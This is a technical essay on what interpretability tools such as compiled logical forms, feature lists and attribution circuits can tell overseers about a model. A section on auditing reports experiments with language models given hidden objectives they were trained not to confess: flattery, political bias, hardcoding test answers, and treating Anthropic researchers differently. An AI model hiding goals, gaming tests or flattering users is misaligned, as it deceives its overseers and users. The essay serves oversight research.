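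The remaining recipes, except the one for sufficient reasons, need an operation that Audemard and colleagues call optimisation, which is not in the 2002 map. Each variable gets a weight, and the operation keeps only the satisfying assignments with the lowest total weight. DNNF supports it. The algorithm finds the lowest total in one pass from the leaves, adding the children's totals at each "and" node and taking the smallest at each "or" node.

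Weights can measure how many variables differ between two inputs. Suppose an overseer considers a typical executed action to be authorised, harmless, confirmed and monitored. A, C and M, which are true in this prototype, get a weight of −1, and D gets a weight of 1. An input's total weight plus three is then the number of variables on which it differs from the prototype. Reversing the signs and minimising finds the member of the class farthest from the prototype. For executed actions, this is the destructive, unconfirmed and unmonitored one, at a distance of 3, which the overseer would find even if they had never thought to ask about that combination.

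A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be dropped. An algorithm can find one by starting with the whole input and trying to drop each value in turn, using an implicant test to check that the remaining values still guarantee the decision. For example, suppose the model refuses an authorised (A), destructive (D), unconfirmed (not C) action in a monitored session (M). A can be dropped because the model also refuses the action when it is unauthorised. None of the other three values can be dropped, so the sufficient reason is "D, not C, and M". The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the values. For an authorised, harmless, confirmed and monitored action, it returns "A and C" if it tries to drop "not D" before C, and "A and not D" otherwise.

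### The smallest change

In the counterfactual query, the overseer asked for the smallest change that would have reversed this refusal. Audemard and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as an input that the model puts in the desired class and that differs from the original in as few variables as possible. The procedure for finding such inputs conditions on the desired class, sets the weights to measure distance from the original input, minimises that distance, and lists the results.

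The refusal question has three answers, each requiring one change: make the action harmless, get it confirmed, or switch off monitoring. All three are correct, but an overseer is unlikely to want to recommend the third. Conditioning on M being true before minimising removes that answer.

Asking for the fewest changes can also hide some ways to reverse a decision. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a related notion, the necessary reason, which identifies changes that are minimal in a different sense, because no part of the change would be enough to reverse the decision. For the refusal, both criteria give the same three answers, but they differ for an action that the model executes because it is authorised, harmless, confirmed and unmonitored. Withdrawing authorisation would be enough to make the model refuse. Making the action destructive, unconfirmed and monitored would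 also make it refuse, and no two of those three changes would be enough. A search for the fewest changes finds only the first route and misses the model's only other ground for refusing.

For each question, the table shows which operations are enough and a form that Audemard and colleagues found suitable. Structured decision-DNNF is decision-DNNF that follows a vtree.

| Question | Operations that are enough | Suitable form |
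|---|---|---|
| How many inputs are in the class? | Conditioning, counting | d-DNNF |
| Which inputs are in it? | Conditioning, enumeration | DNNF |
| Is a variable mandatory or forbidden? | Conditioning, consistency | DNNF |
| Is a variable irrelevant? | Conditioning, forgetting, equivalence | Structured decision-DNNF |
| Is the class monotone in a variable? | Conditioning, forgetting, sentential entailment | Structured decision-DNNF |
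| How far is its farthest member from a prototype? | Conditioning, optimisation, enumeration | DNNF |
| What is one sufficient reason for a decision? | Conditioning, forgetting, implicant | Decision-DNNF |
| What are the nearest inputs with another decision? | Conditioning, optimisation, enumeration | DNNF |

DNNF, the most succinct of these forms, is enough to answer all three of the overseer's original questions. Whether monitoring matters is harder to answer because that requires comparing two functions.

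Three rows require forgetting, which decision-DNNF does not support in general. Forgetting works here because the inputs determine every variable that the recipe forgets. To forget z, an algorithm replaces each test of z with a plain "or" of its two branches. Each input gives z only one value, so no input is compatible with both branches. The "or" is therefore still deterministic, and the result is a d-DNNF.

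### Conditioning and intervention

So far, every change has been to the model's inputs. An overseer may also want to know what the model would have done if someone had held the neuron h at zero, which means forcing z to be true. This is different from conditioning on z.

Once we condition on z being false, the first statement holds only if D is true, C is false and M is true. Only A is still free, so 2 of the 16 inputs remain, and the model refuses both. Conditioning selects the inputs on which z is already false.

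An intervention replaces the first statement with "z is false" and leaves the second unchanged. Nothing restricts A, D, C and M any more, so all 16 inputs remain possible. E requires z to be true, so every output is a refusal.

| Operation | Inputs that remain | Executions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on z false | 2 | 0 |
| Force z false | 16 | 0 |
| Condition on z true | 14 | 7 |
| Force z true | 16 | 8 |

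The eighth execution in the last row is the authorised, destructive, unconfirmed and monitored action that the model refused. Holding h at zero would have reversed only that refusal. Conditioning on z being true cannot show this, because it discards the refused input.

In this table, the share of executions is the same whether we condition on z or force it, but only because A is independent of z. Suppose instead that people authorise exactly the actions they confirm, and the eight remaining combinations are equally likely. The model then executes 4 of the 7 actions for which z is true. If someone forces z to be true, the model executes 4 of 8. An overseer who read the first figure as the effect of the intervention would overestimate that effect.

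None of the eight transformations in Darwiche and Marquis's map is an intervention. Their framework can't include one, because it requires equivalent formulas to give equivalent results. Suppose the second statement instead made E true exactly when A is true and either D is false, C is true, or M is false. The same 16 assignments would satisfy the formula, so it would be equivalent to the original. But E would no longer depend on z, so forcing z to be false would leave all 7 executions in place. The two formulas are equivalent but respond differently to the same intervention.

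Compiling can erase this difference. An OBDD with a fixed variable order is canonical, so both formulas compile to the same diagram. The diagram doesn't show which formula it came from or what an intervention would do.

Forgetting goes further, because it removes z altogether, so z can no longer be forced to a value. Adding z back does not help. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) describes a common way to update a set of beliefs after an action: forget the variables that the change concerns, then add the change. Forgetting z and then adding "z is false" keeps all 16 inputs, as an intervention should. But the model still executes 7 of them, because forgetting z has connected E directly to the inputs.

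An overseer who knows in advance which components to test can build the intervention into the formula before compiling it. For example, the first statement could define z as true exactly when (not D, or C, or not M) is true and a new switch variable, s, is false. Conditioning on s being true then forces z to be false. But each switch adds a variable and may make the compiled form larger.

### Circuits that keep the mechanisms

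Causal inference has a more general solution. A structural causal model contains a function, called a mechanism, for each variable that other variables determine. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. In *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits*, Darwiche (2022) compiles the model's graph into an arithmetic circuit, which adds and multiplies numbers. Each mechanism's parameters remain available after compilation as separate inputs to the circuit.

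The circuit computes a sum with one term for each combination of values. Each term is a product of probabilities and parameters, and it is zero if any variable disagrees with its mechanism. To find the probability of an observation, an algorithm removes the terms that conflict with the observation and evaluates the circuit. To find the effect of an intervention on z, it also sets all of z's parameters to 1, so that z's mechanism no longer makes any terms zero.

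With 16 equally likely inputs, removing the terms in which z is true leaves a total of 2/16, the probability that z is false. If we also set z's parameters to 1, the total rises to 1, all of it from refusals. Both calculations take time linear in the size of the circuit.

*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) notes that the circuit's size can be exponential in the worst case, because exact inference is inherently hard. But older methods need computation exponential in the graph's treewidth for every query. Darwiche's method can produce much smaller circuits than treewidth suggests, because it uses the fact that each mechanism is a function, even when that function is unknown. In one family of graphs, treewidth grows with n, but circuit size is proportional to only n².

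These methods need to know which variable depends on which, but many circuits are learned from data and represent only how often combinations of values occur together. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) notes that an exact causal reading of such circuits had remained an open problem. It gives structural conditions under which a circuit can calculate the effect of an intervention in polynomial time by adjusting for common causes. Someone still has to supply the causal assumptions that justify the adjustment.

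Trained networks are easier in this respect because their weights specify every mechanism. For a single known input, an overseer can force z and run the rest of the model. Questions about all inputs at once, or about many possible interventions, are harder.

### Which models can answer without compilation?

Some models are easy to query as they are. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) tested seven families of models on nine queries. Eight are in the table of recipes. The ninth is to find the inputs that get the same decision as a given input with as few variables switched on as possible, without switching on any that were off.

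Decision trees support all nine in polynomial time. For operations that return a list, this means polynomial time between one result and the next. The other six families support none of the nine in polynomial time unless P equals NP. These are DNF formulas, decision lists (ordered if-then rules), random forests, boosted trees (whose votes are weighted), Boolean multilayer perceptrons, and binarized neural networks (in which nearly all weights and activations are 1 or −1).

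Decision trees do not support forgetting, but it isn't needed here because there are only two classes and no intermediate variables, and swapping the labels on the leaves turns a tree for one class into a tree for the other. The operations in the recipes are therefore sufficient to answer a question, but not always necessary.

The first of the hardness proof's two steps shows that each query is hard for CNF formulas, which are lists of conditions that must all hold. For counterfactuals, the proof starts with any such list and adds a new variable and the condition that at least one variable is false. The input with every variable true breaks the added condition, so the model rejects it. The model accepts some other input exactly when the original conditions can all be met, since the new variable can be the false one. A fast method for finding counterfactuals would therefore also be a fast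 way to check whether the conditions in any list can all be met.

The second step converts CNF formulas into the other models. A random forest can represent k conditions with one tree per condition and k − 1 trees that always vote no, so the majority votes yes only if every condition holds. The small model needs three trees: one tests A, one tests (not D, or C, or not M), and one always votes no.

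DNF fails all nine queries, even though the map shows that it supports consistency and enumeration, because each query must work for both classes. Listing the inputs that a DNF accepts is easy, but listing those it rejects is hard because the negation of a DNF is a CNF. An overseer who asks only about accepted inputs can use a DNF for more queries than this result suggests.

The comparison also leaves out size. A decision tree for the parity of 20 variables needs 1,048,576 leaves, while an OBDD for the same function needs 39 decision nodes. The perfect score also depends on which queries are chosen. Finding one sufficient reason is easy for a decision tree, but Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest one is NP-complete even for trees.

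Barceló and colleagues also studied perceptrons, which consist of a single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's decision is easy to find, because the weights show how much each input contributes. An algorithm can find the smallest change that reverses a decision by flipping the variables with the largest contributions first. Counting the accepted inputs is #P-complete, but a fast approximation exists. For networks with hidden layers, even approximate counting is hard under standard assumptions.

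A network's depth also affects how hard these questions are to answer. Barceló and colleagues limited the precision of the weights and used a finer measure of difficulty, which treats the number of allowed changes as a small separate quantity. By this measure, finding a small change that reverses a decision is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, assuming that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse.

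### One decision or all of them

Overseers ask some questions about a single decision and others about a model's behaviour as a whole. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares the two. A local sufficient reason fixes the output for one input, while a global one is a set of variables whose values always determine the output. The table gives the paper's results for FBDDs and for networks with hidden layers, omitting "complete" after each class. Π₂ᵖ contains the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

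| Question | FBDD, one decision | FBDD, all inputs | Network, one decision | Network, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of variables sufficient? | P | P | coNP | coNP |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k variables? | NP | P | Σ₂ᵖ | coNP |
| What share of completions keeps the decision? | P | P | #P | #P |
| Is a variable redundant? | coNP | P | Π₂ᵖ | coNP |
| Is a variable necessary? | P | P | P | coNP |

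In networks, it is harder to determine whether a variable is necessary for all inputs than for one. Testing necessity for one decision only requires flipping the variable and running the network again, while the question for all inputs is coNP-complete.

A small set of input variables that determines a model's output is easier to find for all inputs at once than for a single input. For a single input, the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the smallest may be hard to find among them. Bassan and colleagues proved that only one minimal set works for all inputs. An algorithm can find it by trying to drop each variable once, in any order. For a network with n input variables, this takes n calls to a verification tool, each of which may still be slow.

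Perceptrons show the opposite pattern. Checking a sufficient set, or finding the smallest one, takes polynomial time for one decision but is coNP-complete for all inputs. Each weight's contribution is easy to work out for a known input, but not for every input at once.

It is safer to rely on the all-inputs column only for decision trees, not for FBDDs. If any two FBDDs are joined under a test of a new variable, that variable is redundant exactly when the two diagrams are equivalent. A fast test for redundancy would therefore also be a fast test for equivalence, which Darwiche and Marquis listed as an open problem. The proof that Bassan and colleagues outline compares pairs of leaves, which is enough for decision trees because each leaf ends a single path, but FBDDs can merge many paths into one leaf.

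An easier question can also have a less useful answer. The minimal global reason contains every variable that can change the output for at least one input. In the small model, changing D, C or M reverses the refusal discussed above, and changing A reverses any execution, so the minimal global reason is all four variables. An overseer can learn from this that monitoring sometimes matters, but needs the sufficient reason for the refusal, "D, not C, and M", to learn when.

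## What can a list of features answer?

The recipes in the previous section start from a formula that gives the model's output for every input. A feature list specifies less about the model, but researchers can produce one even for language models with billions of weights.

### How researchers make a feature list

At any given point inside a network, the activity on one piece of text is a row of numbers, or vector, v. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites v as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder E turns v into a set of strengths, f = E(v), one for each direction. Its decoder D multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. As Barez and colleagues describe it, training minimises the average, over a large body of text, of

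‖v − D(f)‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|).

The first term measures how much of v the reconstruction misses. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most strengths to zero on any one input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The directions usually have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, without setting any strength to zero.

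The dictionary normally has several times as many directions as v has numbers. If v has 4,096 numbers, a dictionary eight times that size has 32,768 directions. Some newer designs replace the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest strengths, where k is commonly between 32 and 150.

A transcoder uses the same idea to imitate a step of the computation. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention alternates with blocks of ordinary neurons called MLP blocks. A transcoder takes an MLP block's input and predicts its output, again through a few active units.

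Neither method names its units. A language model labels each unit by summarising the texts that activate it most, so the label may leave out the unit's weaker activity and its effect on the rest of the model.

### The return to single neurons

Researchers began training these second networks because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several 2026 papers dispute that. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the units of a sparse autoencoder.

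A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the models and tools changed in between. Cammarata also warns that the share depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job.

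Part of the disagreement is about whether to look only at what makes a neuron fire or also at what it adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). An automatically written description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

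Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether a neuron's behaviour can be predicted from its description. They worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than telling them from passages that nearly activate it.

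The lists may also get longer as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rose about twentyfold.

For an overseer, neurons have one clear advantage over learned features. They are already part of the model, so no second network's errors or training history can affect the list. This does not necessarily mean that neurons support more queries.

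### Which questions have an answer

A feature list is a set of labeled functions f₁, f₂, …, fₙ. Each function takes an input to the model and returns a number. The list contains no rule for computing the model's output from these numbers.

This matters because models with the same feature list can behave differently. In the small model, the list has a single entry, h, labelled "destructive, unconfirmed and monitored", and the second neuron computes max(0, A − h). Now consider two other models with the same first neuron:

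- In one, the second neuron computes max(0, A). This model executes every authorised action, including the dangerous ones.
- In the other, it computes max(0, 1 − h). This model ignores authorisation and executes 14 of the 16 inputs.

All three models have the same h on every input, so they have the same list. But the first and third never execute a destructive, unconfirmed action in a monitored session, while the second does. The first two refuse every unauthorised action, and the third executes seven of the eight. Someone with only the list can't answer either question, however much computing time they have. The complexity classes in the earlier sections don't apply here, because they measure how long it takes to find an answer that the representation determines.

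*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that it uses. The second model also illustrates this distinction, because it detects the dangerous combination perfectly but doesn't use the result.

Other questions are about the features themselves, and the easiest is which features are active on a given input. Answering it takes one run of the model, plus one pass through the encoder if the features come from a sparse autoencoder. Finding units that respond to one set of examples and not to another is also easy, since an algorithm can run the model once on each example and then check each unit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call such units gnostic neurons and report that they can be found in polynomial time.

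Telling whether a feature can ever be active is much harder. It is simple for h, because h depends directly on three inputs. But the construction by Barceló and colleagues described earlier shows that a unit deep in a network can compute any logical formula, so deciding whether some input activates it is NP-hard in general. Testing a large sample of text isn't enough either, because the highest activation in the sample is only a lower bound on the highest possible activation. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write new text from a neuron's description, and some of that text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

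| Question | What answering it takes |
|---|---|
| Which features are active on this input? | One run of the model |
| Which units respond to these examples and not to those? | One run for each example |
| Can this feature ever be active? | A search over inputs, NP-hard in general |
| What would the output be on this input if the feature had another value? | One run with the feature forced to that value |
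| Can the model ever do this, or does it always do that? | A rule from features to outputs |

The overseer can supply the missing rule in two ways. They can keep the rest of the network, but then the questions are about a neural network again, and are as hard to answer as such questions usually are. Or they can write a simpler rule, such as "execute when A is true and h is zero". This rule is a formula that a program can compile and query, but someone then has to show that it matches the model.

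### Steering one input at a time

Researchers often steer a model by forcing a feature to a chosen value, or adding its direction to the model's activity, and then running the rest of the model. Steering is an intervention in the sense of the previous section, and it answers a counterfactual query about one input. Holding h at zero reverses only one of the small model's decisions, its refusal of the action that is authorised, destructive, unconfirmed and monitored. It changes nothing in the model that executes every authorised action. One run of each model is therefore enough to tell them apart, provided the overseer picks that input.

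Looking through texts on which a feature is active only selects inputs, as conditioning does, so it cannot show what the feature causes. The feature's label doesn't show this either. A feature list also leaves out the feature's downstream connections, which predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour, according to a preliminary result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

Even a clear result can leave a feature's role uncertain. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers switch off some attention heads, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean that the component is unimportant or that later parts compensated for its loss.

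### How storage affects look-ups

Even when a list can answer a question, an overseer has to find the right entry among thousands. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* tests how much this search depends on how researchers store their results. It introduces a format called the Manifestation Unit Protocol, which gives each component of a network a record with up to six fields: its identifier, the concepts it is associated with, its relations to other components, its statistics, instructions for manipulating it and, for attention heads, measurements of how they behave. The experiments keep the analyses the same and change only how a program stores and searches them.

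When the program searched the structured records, an average of 89.6% of the top five results were relevant for one image model and 96.8% for the other, with 50 queries per model. A largely keyword-based search over the same statistics scored 18.0% and 20.4%. When the statistics were in ordinary prose, the figures fell to 3.7% and 2.8%.

Adding more structure did not always improve the search. On GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, searching only the concepts and relations fields found 41% of the relevant heads in the first 30 results, while searching all six fields found about 20%. The six-field search did no better than one in which the experimenters randomly divided the text of the concepts and relations fields into two groups.

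The records also led to useful interventions. In an image classifier with 224 filters, the program retrieved eight filters associated with a target class, and the experimenters multiplied their activity by 30, 50 or 70. This switched the classifier's answer to the target class in 76.3% of trials, against 6.7% for eight random filters. Such large factors push the network far outside its normal operation, so switching the filters off may be a more informative test. On images the classifier had got right, switching off the eight filters for a class reduced accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while switching off random filters reduced it by 3.6 percentage points. A comparable test on GPT-2 of whether the retrieved heads individually drive the behaviour found no significant effect.

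These improvements are large, but they were measured in small models and on queries generated by a program. All the queries were look-ups or interventions on particular inputs, which a feature list already supports. Better storage can cut the two-minute search through a notebook to a second, but it doesn't add a rule that maps features to outputs.

### What a list may leave out

If a look-up finds no feature for a concept, the model may still represent that concept, because the training objective can leave the concept's own unit inactive. Suppose v is (1, 1), and the dictionary contains the direction (1, 0) for "destructive", (0, 1) for "unconfirmed", and (0.71, 0.71) for the two together. The first two directions, each with strength 1, reconstruct v with a penalty of 2λ. The third reconstructs v alone, with strength 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favours the lower penalty, so the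 "destructive" unit stays inactive on a destructive action.

Barez and colleagues describe this problem, called feature absorption, in real dictionaries. A unit for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a unit specific to that word fires instead. An overseer who used the first unit as an alarm would get a false negative. They also report that 10–50% of the units in a poorly tuned autoencoder may rarely activate, and that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features.

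The example also shows why the dictionary is not unique, since both versions reconstruct v perfectly. Mathematicians can guarantee a unique dictionary when its directions are close to perpendicular, but the directions in large language models probably aren't. Hu and colleagues note that the space spanned by a set of features can be reproducible even when the individual features are not. This only partly helps an overseer, who looks up individual features.

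A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a list of features is complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activity generated from known features. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data.

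Using activity from real models, they compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the directions or the activation patterns were partly random. The random versions scored nearly as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few units (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, add that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Good scores on these tests therefore cannot show that trained autoencoders have learned the model's own concepts, though these results don't prove that they learn nothing.

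A list of neurons avoids the problems of reconstruction and uniqueness. However, its labels can still be wrong or too narrow, as with the "John" neuron, and it doesn't include a rule for getting from the neurons to the output. When an overseer already knows which concept to look for, a detector trained on labelled examples may be the better tool. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons selected by an AI agent or a simple search generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained detectors.

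### Looking for hidden behaviour

The hardest test for a feature list is an audit in which the investigator isn't told what to look for. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective. The teams could combine several kinds of evidence, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made that comparison with AI investigators, which can repeat an audit many times. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two methods of implanting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. At the end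 it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings of texts for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of target. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because steered targets often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those instead.

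How the investigator received the features may partly explain this. The tool ran the target on 50 general prompts and listed the most active features. A behaviour that appears only in a particular setting may not activate any feature that reveals it on such prompts. One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that looked inside the model helped to find this behaviour. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation led to the right answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had implanted the behaviour.

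In other cases the list contained the clue and the investigator missed it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues note that how a tool is presented may matter less as agents become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model. They also caution that all the main results come from one base model with implanted behaviours, which may be easier to find than behaviours that arise on their own.

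But in one of their cases, a feature list suggested what to ask about, which the queries in the earlier sections can't do. A model was trained to be sceptical about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the feature list, it succeeded in 8, because the active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy. Some other tools did better, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

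Before running a consistency query, someone has to state the condition using variables that have already been chosen. Searching for the executed action farthest from a prototype can turn up combinations that nobody had thought of, but only combinations of variables already in the formula. The small model's formula contains only A, D, C and M, so no query on it could have led anyone to consider regulation.

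## What can a mechanistic circuit answer, and how hard is it to find?

A feature list has no rule for getting from the features to the output. A mechanistic circuit supplies part of that rule because it includes connections as well as components. In the small model, the path from D, C and M through h to the output shows that an active h makes the model refuse.

An overseer has to find a mechanistic circuit first, then do more work to answer each question with it. A circuit that is easy to find can still be hard to query, so the two tasks need separate treatment.

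### How researchers search

Researchers usually start by choosing a set of inputs that shows a behaviour, as *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes. They then represent the model as a graph of components and connections and look for a small subgraph that is necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, or both. The components may be neurons, attention heads or learned features.

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and watching the output. The simplest change is ablation, which removes the component, often by setting its activity to zero. For example, holding h at zero in the previous section reversed only one of the small model's decisions.

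Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value. If a neuron's activity is normally close to 5, setting it to zero may disturb the rest of the network without revealing much about the neuron's role. Some researchers use the neuron's average activity instead. Others use activation patching, which copies the value from a run on a different input. For example, the small model executes an authorised, destructive action in a monitored session if someone has confirmed it. If we rerun that input with h copied from the unconfirmed version, the model refuses. Since we changed only h, this shows that changing h is enough to change the decision.

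Each test requires a run of the model, and a large model has many components. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a greedy pruning algorithm, which removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour changes little. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of many patches together. It multiplies the size of each patch by a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that component. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that the main computation in a leading version is two forward passes and one backward pass per input. These estimates may be inaccurate for large patches, because the gradient only measures the response to a tiny change.

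The circuit that researchers find also depends on their choice of inputs. *Certified Circuits* cites evidence that a leading method for finding circuits produces markedly different ones when researchers merely paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour.

### One attribution graph, step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that explains a single output on a single prompt. It replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. In an 18-layer model, the largest version of this replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although the test excluded prompts that were easy for the original.

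To study a particular prompt, the method adds error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. It also freezes the attention patterns and part of the normalisation at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the original output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms change with the input.

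With these parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the combined strength of the direct paths from s to t. The incoming edges of t add up to its total input, and t is active if that total exceeds a threshold.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a pruning step scores each node by the strength of all its paths to the output and drops the weakest nodes. The default settings remove about 90% of nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Ameisen and colleagues then grouped related features by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates this grouping.

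Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The simplified graph has these steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
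3. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital both activate features that promote the word "Austin".
4. These features make "Austin" the most likely next word.

A shortcut that bypasses the intermediate steps also contributes to the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

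These are counterfactual queries about internal components, and the answers fit the graph well. However, Lindsey and colleagues present this example as a success, and they say the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Some failures come from freezing attention, because the graph then can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that marks text following the letter B, which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and it may answer a question because something has suppressed them.

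Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions with interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when they ablated the first. But when they made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the results diverged further with every layer after the change.

### The search as a computational problem

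Instead of testing a particular search method, we can ask whether any fast method could always succeed. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this question for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of ordinary neurons in layers. They define a mechanistic circuit as a subset of the neurons together with the connections among them. Their template for a search problem is:

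*Given a network M, find a mechanistic circuit C of a stated size such that C(x) = M(x) on the stated inputs, or report that none exists.*

Problems that fit the template can limit the size of C to some number u, ask for the smallest possible C, or allow any size. They can also require C to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of C would work. Coverage is local if C must match the model on known inputs, typically just one, and global if C must match it on every possible input.

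If we remove h from the small model, the remaining neurons compute max(0, A), which matches the model on 15 of the 16 inputs. This mechanistic circuit is locally sufficient for each of those 15 inputs but not globally sufficient. A test set that omitted the other input would not reveal the failure.

The table shows how hard some of these problems are. All except robustness and the two quasi-minimal problems ask for a set of limited size. "Open" means the answer is unknown.

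| Query | What it asks | Local coverage | Global coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Which neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient | Which do so with no smaller part that would do? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient | Which do so, and which one of them breaks the result if removed? | P | open |
| Ablation | Which neurons change the output if removed from the network? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
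| Clamping | Which change the output if held at a given value? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching | Which produce another input's output if given their values from that input? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Quasi-minimal patching | Which do so, and which one of them is a breaking point? | P | open |
| Necessary | Which set has at least one neuron in every sufficient mechanistic circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
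| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |

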